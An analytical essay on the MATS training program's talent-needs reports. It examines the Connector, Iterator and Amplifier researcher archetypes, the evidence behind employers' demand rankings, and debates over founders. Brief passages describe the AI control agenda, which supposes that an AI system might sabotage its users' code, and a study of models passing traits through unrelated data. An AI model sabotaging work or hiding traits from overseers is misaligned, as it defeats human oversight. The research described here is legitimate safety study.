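# Researcher Archetypes in AI Safety Talent-Needs Reports

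## Training programs, employers and the two MATS interview studies

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The field is young and short of experienced people, and several training programs now supply its employers with researchers. The largest, MATS, interviews employers about the people they want to hire but cannot find, and publishes the answers as talent-needs reports. In May 2024 MATS sorted researchers into three archetypes, or simplified profiles of strengths and weaknesses. The archetypes differ partly in how they relate to a research agenda, which is a connected set of questions and methods that a person or team pursues over years. Connectors set new agendas, Iterators run experiments within existing ones, and Amplifiers manage and scale teams. MATS ranked the three archetypes by how much employers wanted them, and used the same archetypes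 in a second report, based on interviews held in late 2025.

### What a training program does

A MATS fellowship is more like an apprenticeship than a course. Applicants pick one or more broad tracks, such as Empirical or Policy & Governance, and then apply to "streams" within them, each with its own mentors and research agenda. In the Empirical track, MATS first tests applicants on technical implementation and research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth doing. Mentors then rank the applicants they would like to work with, applicants rank the streams, and a matching process uses both rankings to determine offers.

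Fellows in MATS's winter 2027 cohort will work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and meet a mentor for at least an hour a week, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Most fellows have their own project, which they usually scope with their mentor in the early weeks (MATS, 2026). Fellows submit a research plan partway through and present their results at a symposium at the end. A research manager on the MATS staff checks in regularly and helps when a project stalls.

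Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs its own fellowship. One example of the fellows' work is a study of "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference. The effect appeared only when the two models shared a base model.

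Many MATS fellows stay longer than twelve weeks. MATS funds extensions of 6 to 12 months and accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply for one. It estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of the time researchers spend in the program.

Even so, the program is short compared with the time it takes to become a researcher, which is a large part of why MATS asks employers what they want. The first talent-needs report was *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues. The research phase then lasted only ten weeks, while the skills took years to develop. The team therefore thought it more reliable to choose applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a fast learner from scratch. Because MATS relied mainly on selection, it had to know what to select for. yams and colleagues also worried that the field had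 become too large for a few well-placed people to track by intuition.

The program has grown since those interviews. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 63 scholars (now called fellows) and 20 mentors. It had 446 alumni by January 2026, when its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, gave an interview for the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. By August 2026, MATS counted 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors. By its own figures, 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026 were working in AI safety or security.

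Kidd had planned cohorts of 120 fellows for 2026, at a cost of $40,800 for each additional fellow. MATS also added an autumn cohort, which ran from September 28 to December 4, 2026, as it moved to three fellowships a year. It has started a residency of 6 to 24 months for people who already have a substantial body of work, with up to 30 residents a year. MATS used to stand for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security.

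*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. Three MATS cohorts of 120 would make up about a sixth of that total. The review gives acceptance rates below 3% for many of the programs, based on its author's own research, which was unpublished at the time. It also cautions that, outside grantmaking, much of the public evidence on hiring needs comes from Kidd and MATS.

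### The employers

yams and colleagues distinguished several kinds of employer, because an organization's size and purpose affect whom it can use. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. (The 2024 report has "scaling labs" for the same thing.) Their safety teams work inside very large private codebases, so nearly every role demands strong software skills.

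The next group is independent technical organizations, many of them nonprofits. yams and colleagues divided these by full-time equivalents (FTE), which counts two half-time employees as one. Small organizations have fewer than 10 FTE, and most exist to pursue one founder's idea. Growing organizations have 10 to 30 FTE, and by about 20 they have usually begun to need people whose main job is managing others.

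Academic groups have wider interests than frontier labs and most small safety organizations, which focus on the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Academics treat the transformer as one approach among several, and they value work that connects it to older ideas in artificial intelligence. Governance organizations, the fourth kind, work on how governments and companies should control AI. Their staff need to understand how legislatures and agencies work, as well as how AI models work.

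Independent researchers have no employer and live on grants, so grantmakers' preferences matter to them the way hiring managers' preferences matter to job applicants. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. It has also helped to pay for MATS, whose staff thanked it in both reports. When MATS asks funders what they want, it may therefore be asking its own backers, but outsiders cannot tell because the 2024 interviews were anonymous.

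### How MATS ran the two studies

MATS began the first study by checking an often-repeated claim that AI safety's main bottleneck was research leadership. yams and colleagues found early on that this was "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". It applied mostly to mid-sized organizations that wanted more leadership capacity, and even at those organizations the ability to work with people often mattered more than high-level insight. Smaller organizations already had plenty of ideas from their founders and advisers.

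The team held 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours. All were anonymous, and the write-up attributes no general view to a particular person or organization. Anonymity presumably made people more candid about hiring, but it also means that readers get what the team called a "distilled consensus", without transcripts, a list of questions or a count of interviewees from each kind of employer. An even split among frontier labs, small organizations, growing organizations, academia and funders would be about six interviews each. The team left governance organizations out of the analysis because it was not confident it had enough data on them.

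Accounts also differ on who the 31 interviewees were. yams and colleagues described them as "key figures in AI safety", a group that included funders, strategists, policy experts and social scientists as well as senior researchers and the heads of organizations. But Kidd, who had managed and edited the project, said on The Cognitive Revolution that MATS had surveyed "31 different lab leads and hiring managers", seeking the most senior safety person it could reach at every organization that was hiring.

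The difference matters because a hiring manager can report an actual vacancy, while a strategist or policy expert can only offer an opinion about what the field needs. The written description is probably more reliable than Kidd's summary, because it dates from the time of the study and the analysis explicitly draws on interviews with funders, who do not fit that summary. An unknown share of the "demand" in the 2024 report is therefore informed opinion from people who were not hiring.

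The second study was smaller and broader. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman conducted 23 interviews for MATS with hiring managers, research leads and funders to find out how programs like MATS could better prepare people for jobs. He analyzed the interviews and wrote the report alone, with guidance and editing from Kidd. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organizations, which included labs, think tanks, funders, government bodies, nonprofits and for-profit safety companies. Unlike the first study, this one covered governance, though with fewer interviews than the technical side. Teichman called the result "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study", a description that also fits the first study.

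Teichman's main finding was a shortage of senior people who can supervise juniors. The report kept the names of the three archetypes and described a shift in demand among them. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not expressly assessed this, but that the types still seemed "pretty solid" while the emphasis was changing.

I would be careful with comparisons between the two.

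The interviewers, the mix of organizations and the scope all changed, so a different answer in 2025 may reflect a different set of people as well as a change in what employers want.

### The three types and their predecessors

Kidd said the team arrived at the archetypes by compiling its interview notes into three groups. According to yams and colleagues, the archetypes are a loose aid to thinking, few people fit purely into one type, and experienced researchers are often hard to classify at all.

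- A Connector is a conceptual thinker who links theory to experiment and opens new research agendas. Most Connectors can design and run experiments, but they choose among them on the strength of their own theoretical models.
- An Iterator is a strong empirical researcher who makes fast progress by experiment within an existing agenda. The team's central example was Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic who has contributed to a wide range of empirical projects.
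- An Amplifier has enough technical knowledge to follow the research, and is at their best managing people and projects. MATS placed most of its own staff in this group, along with most people in field-building, the work of training, funding and organizing a research field.

Of the four earlier attempts to classify AI safety researchers that yams and colleagues named, Charlie Rogers-Smith's guide *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) comes closest to describing jobs. It took its categories almost word for word from a career FAQ by Rohin Shah. In the guide, research leads add value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, and research contributors by carrying projects out quickly. Each role has a theoretical and an empirical version, though theoretical contributors were so rare that Rogers-Smith knew of only one organization with openings for them. Rogers-Smith concedes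 that nobody can fully separate the two activities, because leads also have to execute and contributors also have to make choices.

This division differs from MATS's. Rogers-Smith gave Paul Christiano and Chris Olah as examples of leads who had set good, novel agendas. Two years later MATS listed Christiano as a Connector and Olah as an Iterator.

In *MATS Models* (2022), John Wentworth described an experiment with that summer's MATS participants, who worked in teams of three as theorist, experimentalist and "distillitator", a blend of distiller and facilitator. Wentworth reasoned that very few of the enormous number of possible theories are true or useful. Experiments provide the information to narrow them down, but experimenting blindly would take far too long, so someone has to work out where to look. Few people are good at both theory and experiment, and it is easier to pair two specialists.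 The distillitator draws out the theorist's half-formed intuitions by asking for examples and restating the idea, without steering it, and then writes up the team's work for everyone else.

Wentworth made each role responsible for a task but encouraged people to do each other's work too. The distillitator looks like a precursor to the Amplifier, since both increase what other people can do, but the distillitator helps two colleagues think, while the Amplifier runs a growing organization.

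Adam Shimi, then at the alignment company Conjecture, began *Mosaic and Palimpsests* (2022) with the economist David Galenson's study of why some painters do their best work young and others late, but went on to classify pieces of research instead of people. A mosaic is a body of work whose parts all fit a structure the researcher had in mind from the start. A palimpsest, named after manuscripts that were scraped and written over, grows by repeated revision of a vague first idea. Shimi's main example of a palimpsest was Christiano's writing, so a MATS Connector can work by constant iteration. One researcher objected to being placed among the mosaics, and Shimi agreed and changed the entry.

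The fourth scheme, the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy's division into prosers and poets, appears in the 2024 report by name only.

yams and colleagues defended their own version as "meaningfully different and valuable", especially for the funding and jobs then available. This is partly right. Rogers-Smith had already covered employers, job titles and whether a lead needs a PhD, so the link to employment was not new in itself. But Rogers-Smith, Wentworth and Shimi had not surveyed employers and funders to find out which kind of person they were short of, and none of the three had a category for the manager who does little research. MATS supplied both. Its types describe what a lab or a grantmaker will pay for as much as they describe researchers, and that ties them to a date. yams and colleagues warned that their priorities held only for the moment of writing, and that their interviewees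 did not agree about what the field would need next.

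## How interview answers became a ranking of demand

MATS turned 31 interviews into a ranking in four steps. It held the interviews, grouped the notes into three types of researcher, sorted the answers by kind of employer, and ranked the types for each kind. Only the last step produces a claim about demand, and yams and colleagues explained it least. They did not say how many interviewees had to agree before one type ranked above another, or how they handled disagreements between people from similar organizations.

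### The 2024 table

The ranking has four entries, which rest on different amounts of interview evidence.

| Kind of employer | Order in 2024 | What the interviews support |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab safety teams | Iterators above Amplifiers | Lab staff were most excited to hire experienced Iterators |
| Small technical organizations (under 10 FTE) | Iterators above machine-learning engineers | Iterators were in high demand; no reported comparison with engineers |
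| Growing technical organizations (10 to 30 FTE) | Amplifiers above Iterators | A strong need for Amplifiers appeared as organizations neared 20 FTE |
| Independent research | Iterators above Connectors | Funders wanted proposals in existing directions; the order of types is an inference |

The ranking of Iterators first at the frontier labs is well supported. Interviewees there had a long backlog of experiments to run and questions that nobody had turned into experiments, and they wanted experienced Iterators to work through both. It is less clear why Amplifiers rank second, because they don't appear in the discussion of frontier labs.

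The entry for small organizations has a similar gap. According to yams and colleagues, these organizations wanted Iterators with some experience, had very little use for another Connector, and could usually rely on their founders for people skills. Machine-learning engineers, who build the software that trains and runs models, appear in the table but not in that discussion. They are also the only job category in a table of archetypes. In a later comment, yams described the related job of research engineer as a good match for Iterators, so this row may compare Iterators with people who are mostly Iterators.

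Several interviewees at growing organizations were looking for an Amplifier at the time, which is evidence of actual vacancies. The evidence linking this need to size is weaker, because MATS compared organizations of different sizes at one moment and did not follow any as they grew. The need appeared near 20 FTE, but the band starts at 10, so the ranking also applies to an organization with 12 staff, even though the interviews support it for one with 20.

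The table's entry for independent research is an inference. Funders told MATS that they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals in a few promising directions, such as those in Open Philanthropy's requests for proposals or the agendas of MATS mentors, and fewer speculative new agendas. yams and colleagues wrote that this "leads us to believe" funders would also prefer researchers with an Iterator's mindset. That is plausible, but the funders were describing research topics, not types of researcher, and a Connector can also apply to work on an established question.

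This is also the only row that includes Connectors, so the table's only explicit judgment about them is the least direct one it contains. The accompanying text gives better evidence, reporting that few organizations showed much interest in hiring Connectors, although most would make an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of good ideas.

Academia has no row. Its representatives mainly wanted more Iterators, but they rated Connectors more highly than frontier labs or small organizations did. Leaving academia out makes demand for Connectors look weaker than it was in the interviews.

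No row ranks all three types, and readers cannot safely combine rows into a full ranking. Growing organizations put Amplifiers above Iterators, and funders apparently put Iterators above Connectors, but these are different people with different needs.

### What "prioritized over" can mean

The original table puts a greater-than sign between the types, defined only as "are prioritized over". An employer can prioritize one type over another by opening more posts for it, by filling its posts first, or by expecting more from each person hired. These can easily produce different rankings. A restaurant, for example, needs more waiters than chefs but cannot open without a chef.

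Kidd has described the ranking as showing how common each need is. *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, Kidd's June 2024 slides for a talk to the AI Alignment Network in Japan, put the same table under the heading "What does the AI safety field need?" In the talk, Kidd summed up the 31 interviews by calling Iterators "the most common need".

That reading fits the frontier labs but not the growing organizations. An organization of 20 people does not want more managers than researchers. It might briefly have more openings for managers if it had grown without hiring any, but the entry makes more sense if it describes how urgent or valuable each hire is. So the same sign seems to mean different things in different rows.

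The heading on Kidd's slide also made the claim broader. MATS had asked what employers and funders wanted, which may differ from what the field needs. yams was more careful in the comments, calling job openings and grantmakers' preferences "a decent proxy" for the gap between the existing workforce and an ideal one.

### The objection from Anthropic

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, disputed the frontier-lab entry in a comment on the 2024 report. The team had said in April 2024 that managers were the most important role it was hiring for. It expected a shortage of managers to limit its growth and was struggling to fill the role. Candidates needed experience in a research or engineering environment, experience managing people and projects, and enthusiasm for the team's agenda.

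The hiring note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) put the interpretability team at 17 people. The team estimated that perhaps 50 full-time jobs existed worldwide in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the mechanisms inside a model. It had hired ten people in 2023 and expected to keep growing substantially into 2025.

These numbers partly explain the disagreement. A team of 17 would fall in the 10 to 30 FTE band if it were an independent organization, and the table ranks Amplifiers first in that band. Because the team is part of a frontier lab, the table ranks Iterators first instead. The size of the group being managed is probably a better guide here than the type of company it belongs to. If so, large labs contain many teams that hire like growing organizations, but the frontier-lab row doesn't show them separately.

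Evidence from one team cannot show that the row is wrong for frontier labs in general, but the need does seem to have lasted. In a later advertisement for a manager on the same team, Anthropic wrote that "few things can accelerate this work more than great managers", though companies tend to make such claims when hiring managers.

yams saw no conflict between the comment and the report, and answered with some arithmetic. One manager makes room for 5 to 10 additional Iterators. If the manager is responsible for about half of the team's output, that manager is "worth" 2.5 to 5 employees. This holds only if the organization could not have taken on those Iterators without the manager, and only if it can find them once the manager has arrived.

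The manager's half share is a rule for dividing credit, and nobody measured it. Under yams's assumptions, none of the 5 to 10 Iterators would be there without the manager, and a manager with no team produces nothing. One could therefore credit either side with everything the team produces, so splitting the output evenly is a reasonable way to avoid counting the same work twice.

An even split between manager and team also halves the credit each Iterator gets for their own output. The manager of a ten-person team then counts for ten times as much as any one Iterator on it, and the manager of a five-person team counts for five times as much. The figure of 2.5 to 5 compares the manager with an employee who keeps full credit for their own work, so it understates how far these assumptions favor the manager.

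In the reply, yams was asking how many of each type MATS should have in a cohort. As a rule of thumb, yams suggested that each new safety team at an existing organization needs one or two Amplifiers and 5 to 10 Iterators. Four new teams would need 4 to 8 Amplifiers and 20 to 40 Iterators. Many organizations also promote managers from staff who have been there for more than a year, so they need to find fewer elsewhere.

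yams also predicted that Anthropic would relax its requirements if a shortage of managers seriously held it back. Google DeepMind had already done something similar by having people managers as well as research leads.

None of this refutes the commenter's objection, which was about the most important vacancy on one team. A team can need ten Iterators and still be right that hiring its next manager matters more than hiring any one of them.

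### Fifty Iterators, ten Amplifiers, one or two Connectors

As yams recalled the interviews, people often made requests like another 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. These numbers are an illustration, not an average. They add up to 61 or 62 new staff, about twice the size of the largest organizations in the growing band, so outside the frontier labs such a request is very unlikely to have been a hiring plan.

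By headcount the order is clear. Iterators would fill about 81% of the posts, Amplifiers 16% and Connectors 2 to 3%.

Applying yams's rule for sharing credit to the same request gives a different result. The request has 50 Iterators and ten Amplifiers, or five Iterators per Amplifier, the low end of the range of 5 to 10. If each Iterator produces one unit of work and the Connectors are left out, the total is 50 units. The rule splits the credit equally between the two groups, giving each 25 units. Each Amplifier therefore gets credit for 2.5 units, five times the half unit credited to each Iterator.

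The best next hire also depends on what an organization is short of at the time, which a table sorted by kind of employer cannot show. If the organization's managers have no spare time, nobody can supervise another Iterator, so it should hire an Amplifier, then five Iterators, then another Amplifier, and so on. Five of every six hires are then Iterators, even though the most valuable hire at the start of each round is an Amplifier. If the managers have spare time, the organization should hire an Iterator next, because another manager would add little.

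Another commenter raised diminishing returns. If 100 people already work on interpretability, they will probably have taken most of the easy problems, so additional Iterators will achieve less. yams replied that the interviewees were pursuing many different agendas, each of which could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if not for a shortage of managers and, to a lesser extent, money. This reply defends the demand for Iterators, but it also implies that the shortage of managers is the main limit on that demand.

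In the same exchange, yams argued that five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector working together on mechanistic interpretability would achieve more than 30 Iterators. At that ratio, a team with 50 Iterators would have ten Amplifiers, the same number as in the typical request, and ten Connectors, although the interviewees asked for one or two.

The difference is probably because most small organizations already have a Connector, their founder, and ask only for the staff they lack. A Connector can therefore be essential to an organization that has little demand for another. Another commenter compared the question to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. yams answered that the team had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organizations.

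### The ranking by impact, tractability and neglectedness

yams and colleagues then ranked the types a second way, using a framework that effective altruists commonly apply when choosing between causes. Impact is how much good something does, tractability is how easy it is to make progress on, and neglectedness is how little attention it already gets. The team applied the framework to the production of each type, first in the general labor market and then within AI safety.

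| Type | In the general labor market | Within AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors | High impact; no known formula for producing or identifying them; highly neglected | Few employers interested; slow and costly to develop; probably too many inexperienced ones |
| Iterators | Quite high impact; harder to produce than Amplifiers; many trained, but often without the right mix of research skill and coding speed | Most employers interested; fairly quick to develop; too few |
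| Amplifiers | Skills abundant; very easy to produce; special training for AI safety perhaps unnecessary | Nearly every employer expects to benefit as it grows; developed mostly through other jobs; too few |

The two columns differ most for Connectors, whom employers in the wider economy prize but AI safety employers mostly do not want. The team also thought Connectors were nearly impossible to hire from outside the field, because the best way to learn to reason about AI safety is to spend a lot of time doing it. Iterators from outside the field can need six months or more of further training, but organizations often succeed with Amplifiers who have had little contact with AI safety.

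According to yams and colleagues, the field was short of Amplifiers because too few managers were coming from other fields and too few technical staff were moving into management. This is puzzling if good managers are plentiful elsewhere and do well when they arrive, since employers could simply hire them. Anthropic's vacancy suggests one explanation, which is that few experienced managers have also worked in a research or engineering environment and care about a particular research agenda.

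Only part of this ranking follows from the interviews, although the team introduced it as a distillation of their results. The interviewees were AI safety specialists and funders, who wouldn't necessarily know what the rest of the economy values, so most of the judgments about the general labor market presumably came from the team's background knowledge.

Within AI safety, the evidence for impact is mostly employers' interest. This shows whom they would like to hire, but is weaker evidence of how much those people would reduce the risks from AI. In its second report, MATS found that employers strongly preferred Iterators, but suggested that training people who set research agendas might have a higher expected value for the field.

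yams and colleagues also inferred from the high demand for Iterators that the field was not doing enough to develop them, so the same interview answers count twice in Iterators' favor, once for impact and once for neglectedness. MATS could have measured neglectedness separately by counting how many people other programs were already training as Iterators. For Connectors, it also drew on the apparently large number of would-be Connectors applying to MATS and similar programs, though it gave no figure.

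The judgments about tractability have the strongest support. Interviewees repeatedly said that study and experiments alone do not fully develop a Connector's conceptual skills, and that Connectors refine their ideas in regular debate with others. MATS could also draw on its experience of training people, but that experience probably favored Iterators, because they can produce results within a ten-week research phase and people who need years to develop rarely can.

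MATS decided to weight its selection toward Iterators because it considered them comparatively easy to identify, train and place in jobs. For a program that wants its fellows to find work, this is a sensible response to the headcounts, whether or not the second ranking is sound. MATS was more timid about Amplifiers. Under yams's rule, a new team should have one or two of them for every 5 to 10 Iterators, but MATS resolved only to avoid decisions that might select strongly against them.

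## Connectors, who set new research agendas

Few employers asked MATS for Connectors, even though many employers work at organizations that a Connector founded. This is partly because a Connector usually needs years to produce anything useful, and those who succeed rarely have to look for a job.

### What a Connector does

AI control is an example of an agenda that came from a Connector. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues developed it at the nonprofit Redwood Research. They assumed that an AI system might be working against its users, and asked what precautions would still let them get useful work out of it safely. The starting point is theoretical, but it leads to experiments, such as having a weaker, more trustworthy model check a stronger model's code for sabotage. Other researchers can then test variations without working out the original argument again.

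yams and colleagues named Shlegeris as a Connector, along with Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner. Hubinger is known for work on learned optimization, the possibility that training gives a model goals of its own that differ from the ones its developers intended. Turner's shard theory treats a trained model as a loose collection of drives, each of which becomes active in certain situations. Turner also helped to develop methods for steering a model by changing its internal activity.

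Kidd explained how a Connector's work differs from an Iterator's in an interview with Haimes, host of the podcast Into AI Safety. As a PhD student in quantum physics, Kidd formed and tested new hypotheses within established theories, which made him an Iterator. Connectors typically bring knowledge from one discipline into another. Kidd once asked Shlegeris how he would produce more people like himself, and Shlegeris recommended reading game theory, evolutionary biology, history and psychology. Shlegeris's own MATS stream, though, typically trains Iterators.

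MATS defines Connectors as people who link theory to experiment and start new research agendas, but a person can do the first without the second. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that fellows had several times brought their own theories into an existing interpretability stream and seen them carried through. An employer with no room for another agenda might still want someone who can do that, but the 2024 report doesn't describe demand for this ability separately.

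### Years of reading and argument

Connectors start slowly because they have to absorb many conceptual models before they can add to them. Kidd described two routes. Shlegeris and Hubinger don't have PhDs but spent years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Most other prominent Connectors, including Turner, spent a long time in scientific PhDs and developed their ideas on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the field's early discussion. Kidd generally expects new agendas to come from people who are already experts in something else.

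Regular debate is especially important for Connectors because, according to yams and colleagues, they are more prone than Iterators to anchoring (holding on to their first idea). An Iterator with a wrong idea will often find out from a failed experiment within days, whereas a Connector may have nothing to go on for months except other people's objections. Those objections help turn an intuition into a threat model (an account of how AI could cause harm), then an agenda, then experiments.

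Some Connectors never get that far. Many of them, especially those who start from ideas about superintelligence, build models of the risk that current evidence can't confirm or refute. yams and colleagues observed that having a complete model of how advanced AI leads to disaster seems to bring prestige, but that very few people can make one that predicts accurately. Connectors who cling to such a model without making it understandable to others can be rejected repeatedly, and then lose the conversations that might have improved it.

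The debate is also hard to provide. The people most worth arguing with have little time, and many work in communities that outsiders can't easily enter. Kidd told Haimes that people who work from the shared AI safety offices in Berkeley and London learn a lot that is never published. An aspiring Connector elsewhere can read the same papers but will miss much of the debate about them.

### Why tests miss them

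yams and colleagues thought Iterators were fairly easy to spot. If two applicants get the same score on a CodeSignal programming test, for example, the faster one is the stronger Iterator. (A commenter called this an overclaim, and Kidd basically agreed.) A few interviewees thought that the same test, or a measure of general intelligence, would pick out Connectors too, but this view was rare. A timed test needs questions with known answers, whereas a Connector is valuable for finding questions that nobody has asked yet.

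The assessment method with the most support was a series of conversations with several experts, usually over weeks, but MATS could not do that for every applicant. One interviewee suggested interviewing everyone who passed a first screen, which they argued would be cheaper and more accurate than tests or written questions. Some mentors already interviewed more than 10% of their applicants.

However, experts are likely to find an idea more promising when it resembles their own, so assessing people through conversation may work worst for those with the most unusual ideas. It also favors people who already know the experts. yams and colleagues noted that people in the field often don't recognize a Connector's potential until the Connector is contributing or at least talking regularly with them.

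MATS concluded that it should function "less as a bootcamp and more as a residency" for Connectors. It would give them regular contact with good researchers and little standardized teaching, and it would put little weight on their short-term output.

MATS has followed this only in part. Fellows who want an extension must submit a research plan that explains the threat model they are addressing and why their project should help. This suits Connectors better than counting papers would, because it tests their reasoning before they have results. But applicants need some tangible research output to have a realistic chance of admission, and the residency that MATS has since created is for people who already have a substantial body of work. The residency may serve established Connectors well, while those still developing have the ordinary fellowship and an extension of up to a year.

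### More ideas than hands

As Teichman put it after the second study for MATS, most organizations have one Connector-like founder with a new agenda "and everyone else iterates". A second Connector would probably want to pursue a different idea with the same few staff.

Heads of organizations also told Kidd that they already had more ideas than they could carry out and needed people to execute them. Kidd's sources here were mostly the field's leading Connectors and people who run labs. They know how many experiments they want to run, but they are poorly placed to judge whether the field needs an agenda that competes with theirs, since most have spent years on the one they chose.

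Employers also doubted the quality of Connectors' ideas. When MATS asked one interviewee whether their organization could use another "big ideas" person, the interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because many such people didn't have very good ones. Even a famous Connector may be of little use to an organization whose leaders don't endorse that person's ideas. This problem mostly affects Connectors, because Iterators can move between agendas fairly easily.

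Kidd put it more bluntly, saying "No one is hiring these people." He said this was because anyone good at this work is already well known, has a job and may well be running an organization. Employers could value Connectors and still have few vacancies for them, if the best Connectors create their own jobs and employers don't trust the rest.

yams and colleagues also worried that the many would-be Connectors applying to training programs might not be equipped to refine their ideas or to lead. Funders' preference for existing directions made it harder still for these people to support themselves while they learned.

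Employers can also get new ideas without hiring a Connector. yams and colleagues expected Iterators with enough experience to fit well in many Connector-shaped roles, which was one reason they selected more Iterators. If they are right, some of today's Iterators will set agendas later, and the shortage of openings for Connectors matters less. But it would take years to find out, and Kidd has advised strong Iterators against dropping their work to look for a new paradigm.

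### Organizations that do not exist yet

The commenter Jamie identified a real gap in the study by comparing it to asking companies how many CEOs they want. A company normally has one CEO, so a survey of hiring managers would find almost no CEO vacancies, however important CEOs were. The number of CEOs an economy needs depends on how many companies it should have, and a hiring manager can't answer that.

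A survey of vacancies would count the Connectors an organization wants to hire, but not those who founded it. In the typical request that yams recalled, Connectors made up roughly 2 to 3% of the new staff. But if an organization with fewer than ten staff has one Connector as its founder, Connectors are more than 10% of its workforce.

When asked on The Cognitive Revolution whether MATS could help someone become a Connector, Kidd named the alumni Jesse Hoogland, Paul Riechers and, to some extent, Marius Hobbhahn. They went on to help found the research organizations Timaeus, Simplex and Apollo Research, respectively.

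Still, the objection shows only that MATS did not measure this demand, not that the demand is large. A new nonprofit needs a funder before it needs staff, so funders are the people to ask about it. MATS interviewed funders, but its write-up covers only their views on independent researchers. If they are equally wary of new organizations with speculative agendas, there may be little money for more Connectors at those organizations either. yams told Jamie that the need for new organizations depended on the overall strategy for AI safety, "which is complicated".

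In November 2025 Kidd returned to the subject in *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post he wrote with ChatGPT. He called it "a lot of hot takes" and acknowledged a conflict of interest, since he heads an AI safety organization. He argued that the field discourages people from starting organizations by giving researchers more status, higher pay and better access to advisers than it gives founders. He also told Haimes that researchers have a standard path to funding, through a strong paper and a reference from a senior colleague, but founders have no clear equivalent.

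The post's main argument was about growth. Kidd wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, but estimated that its working research talent was growing 25% a year. At that rate, the field would be about six times larger after eight years. Tenfold growth would require about 33% a year, and hundredfold growth about 78%.

A commenter who had long judged grant applications replied that this did not require founders, because large organizations such as Anthropic could absorb plenty of people. Kidd's figures support the reply. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that the nonprofit FAR.AI was doubling. Both rates are faster than his hundredfold target requires, though neither organization could keep growing that fast for long. Kidd answered that a great founder would still do more for the field by starting something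 new than by joining one of these organizations.

A better argument for founders is that some work will not happen at any existing organization. Another commenter wrote that the reason to found an organization is to work on a problem "where everyone else is dropping the ball", and worried that Kidd's advice would instead produce a fifth company testing models for dangerous behavior. On this view, the field needs Connectors in particular, because it is short of people who have a new agenda and can build an organization around it.

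Kidd, however, grouped founders with Amplifiers. His post says that the field's preference for researchers drives away "would-be founders and amplifiers." The 2024 report had traced most small organizations to a Connector's vision, but had also said that the field needed Amplifiers to found new ones.

The founders whom Kidd listed include Shlegeris, whom MATS had classed as a Connector, and Dan Hendrycks, whom it had classed as an Iterator, so the list doesn't show which type a founder needs to be. Kidd did not found MATS but took credit for scaling it, and he associates himself with the Amplifiers. The type needed probably depends on the organization. A new research group needs an original agenda, while a training program or an incubator depends more on managing people and raising money. Kidd was writing about both kinds of organization, so even a good estimate of how many founders the field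 lacks would not show how many of them should be Connectors.

Kidd's critics mostly wanted founders who were also thinkers. The commenter with grantmaking experience argued that the founders of the best organizations wrote a lot and worked out their own view of the problem while running them. A startup with a bad idea runs out of customers, but an AI safety nonprofit can go on for years if its funders share the mistake, so it relies more on its founder's judgment. Kidd agreed that founders of research organizations should often lead research papers, but he did not think founders in general needed to publish research or write on forums, as long as they tested their ideas thoroughly.

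The same critic said that the typical MATS participant had become worse, and that half of them could not explain at the end of the program why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd rejected this. He conceded that the share of fellows with a strong Connector disposition seemed to have fallen as MATS moved from theoretical mentors toward empirical ones. But he thought their number had generally risen because the program was larger. He gave no figures for the share or the number. If he is right, MATS is training more potential agenda-setters, but each has proportionally fewer like-minded peers to argue with.

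### What employers want and what alignment needs

Tsvi, a commenter on LessWrong, had a more basic objection to the 2024 report. Even a perfect survey of current and future employers would reveal only what people in the field want, not what it takes to solve alignment. The two could differ greatly if the field's present approaches are failing.

The dispute began with a footnote in which MATS defined technical AI safety as research that mainly studies "the current technological paradigm". Tsvi pointed out that mathematics is technical whether or not it concerns today's models, and suggested calling MATS's subject "prosaic" instead, after Christiano's term for advanced AI that arrives without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Tsvi also wanted newcomers to know that prosaic research suffers from the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look.

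Kidd replied that MATS had not excluded theorists from the interviews and had supported several theoretical agendas, including Wentworth's and Kosoy's. He then amended the footnote. In the new version, yams and colleagues define the subject by "current and future technological paradigms" and say they believe there are few opportunities for theoretical research outside the prosaic approach. Tsvi thought the new footnote was better but contradicted the title. According to the footnote, the report was mainly about the job and funding market, while the title still referred to the talent needs of technical AI safety.

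Kidd responded that "talent needs" meant jobs and funding that could use talent, and that the report covered only the opportunities that existed, not those that ought to exist. Tsvi accepted having misread the phrase, but another reader called the title actively misleading, and MATS changed it from *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* to *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*.

The new title is more accurate, but the report was never purely descriptive. yams and colleagues used the interviews to rank the types by impact and to decide whom MATS should select. A training program that acts on a description of the market treats that description as at least a rough guide to what should happen.

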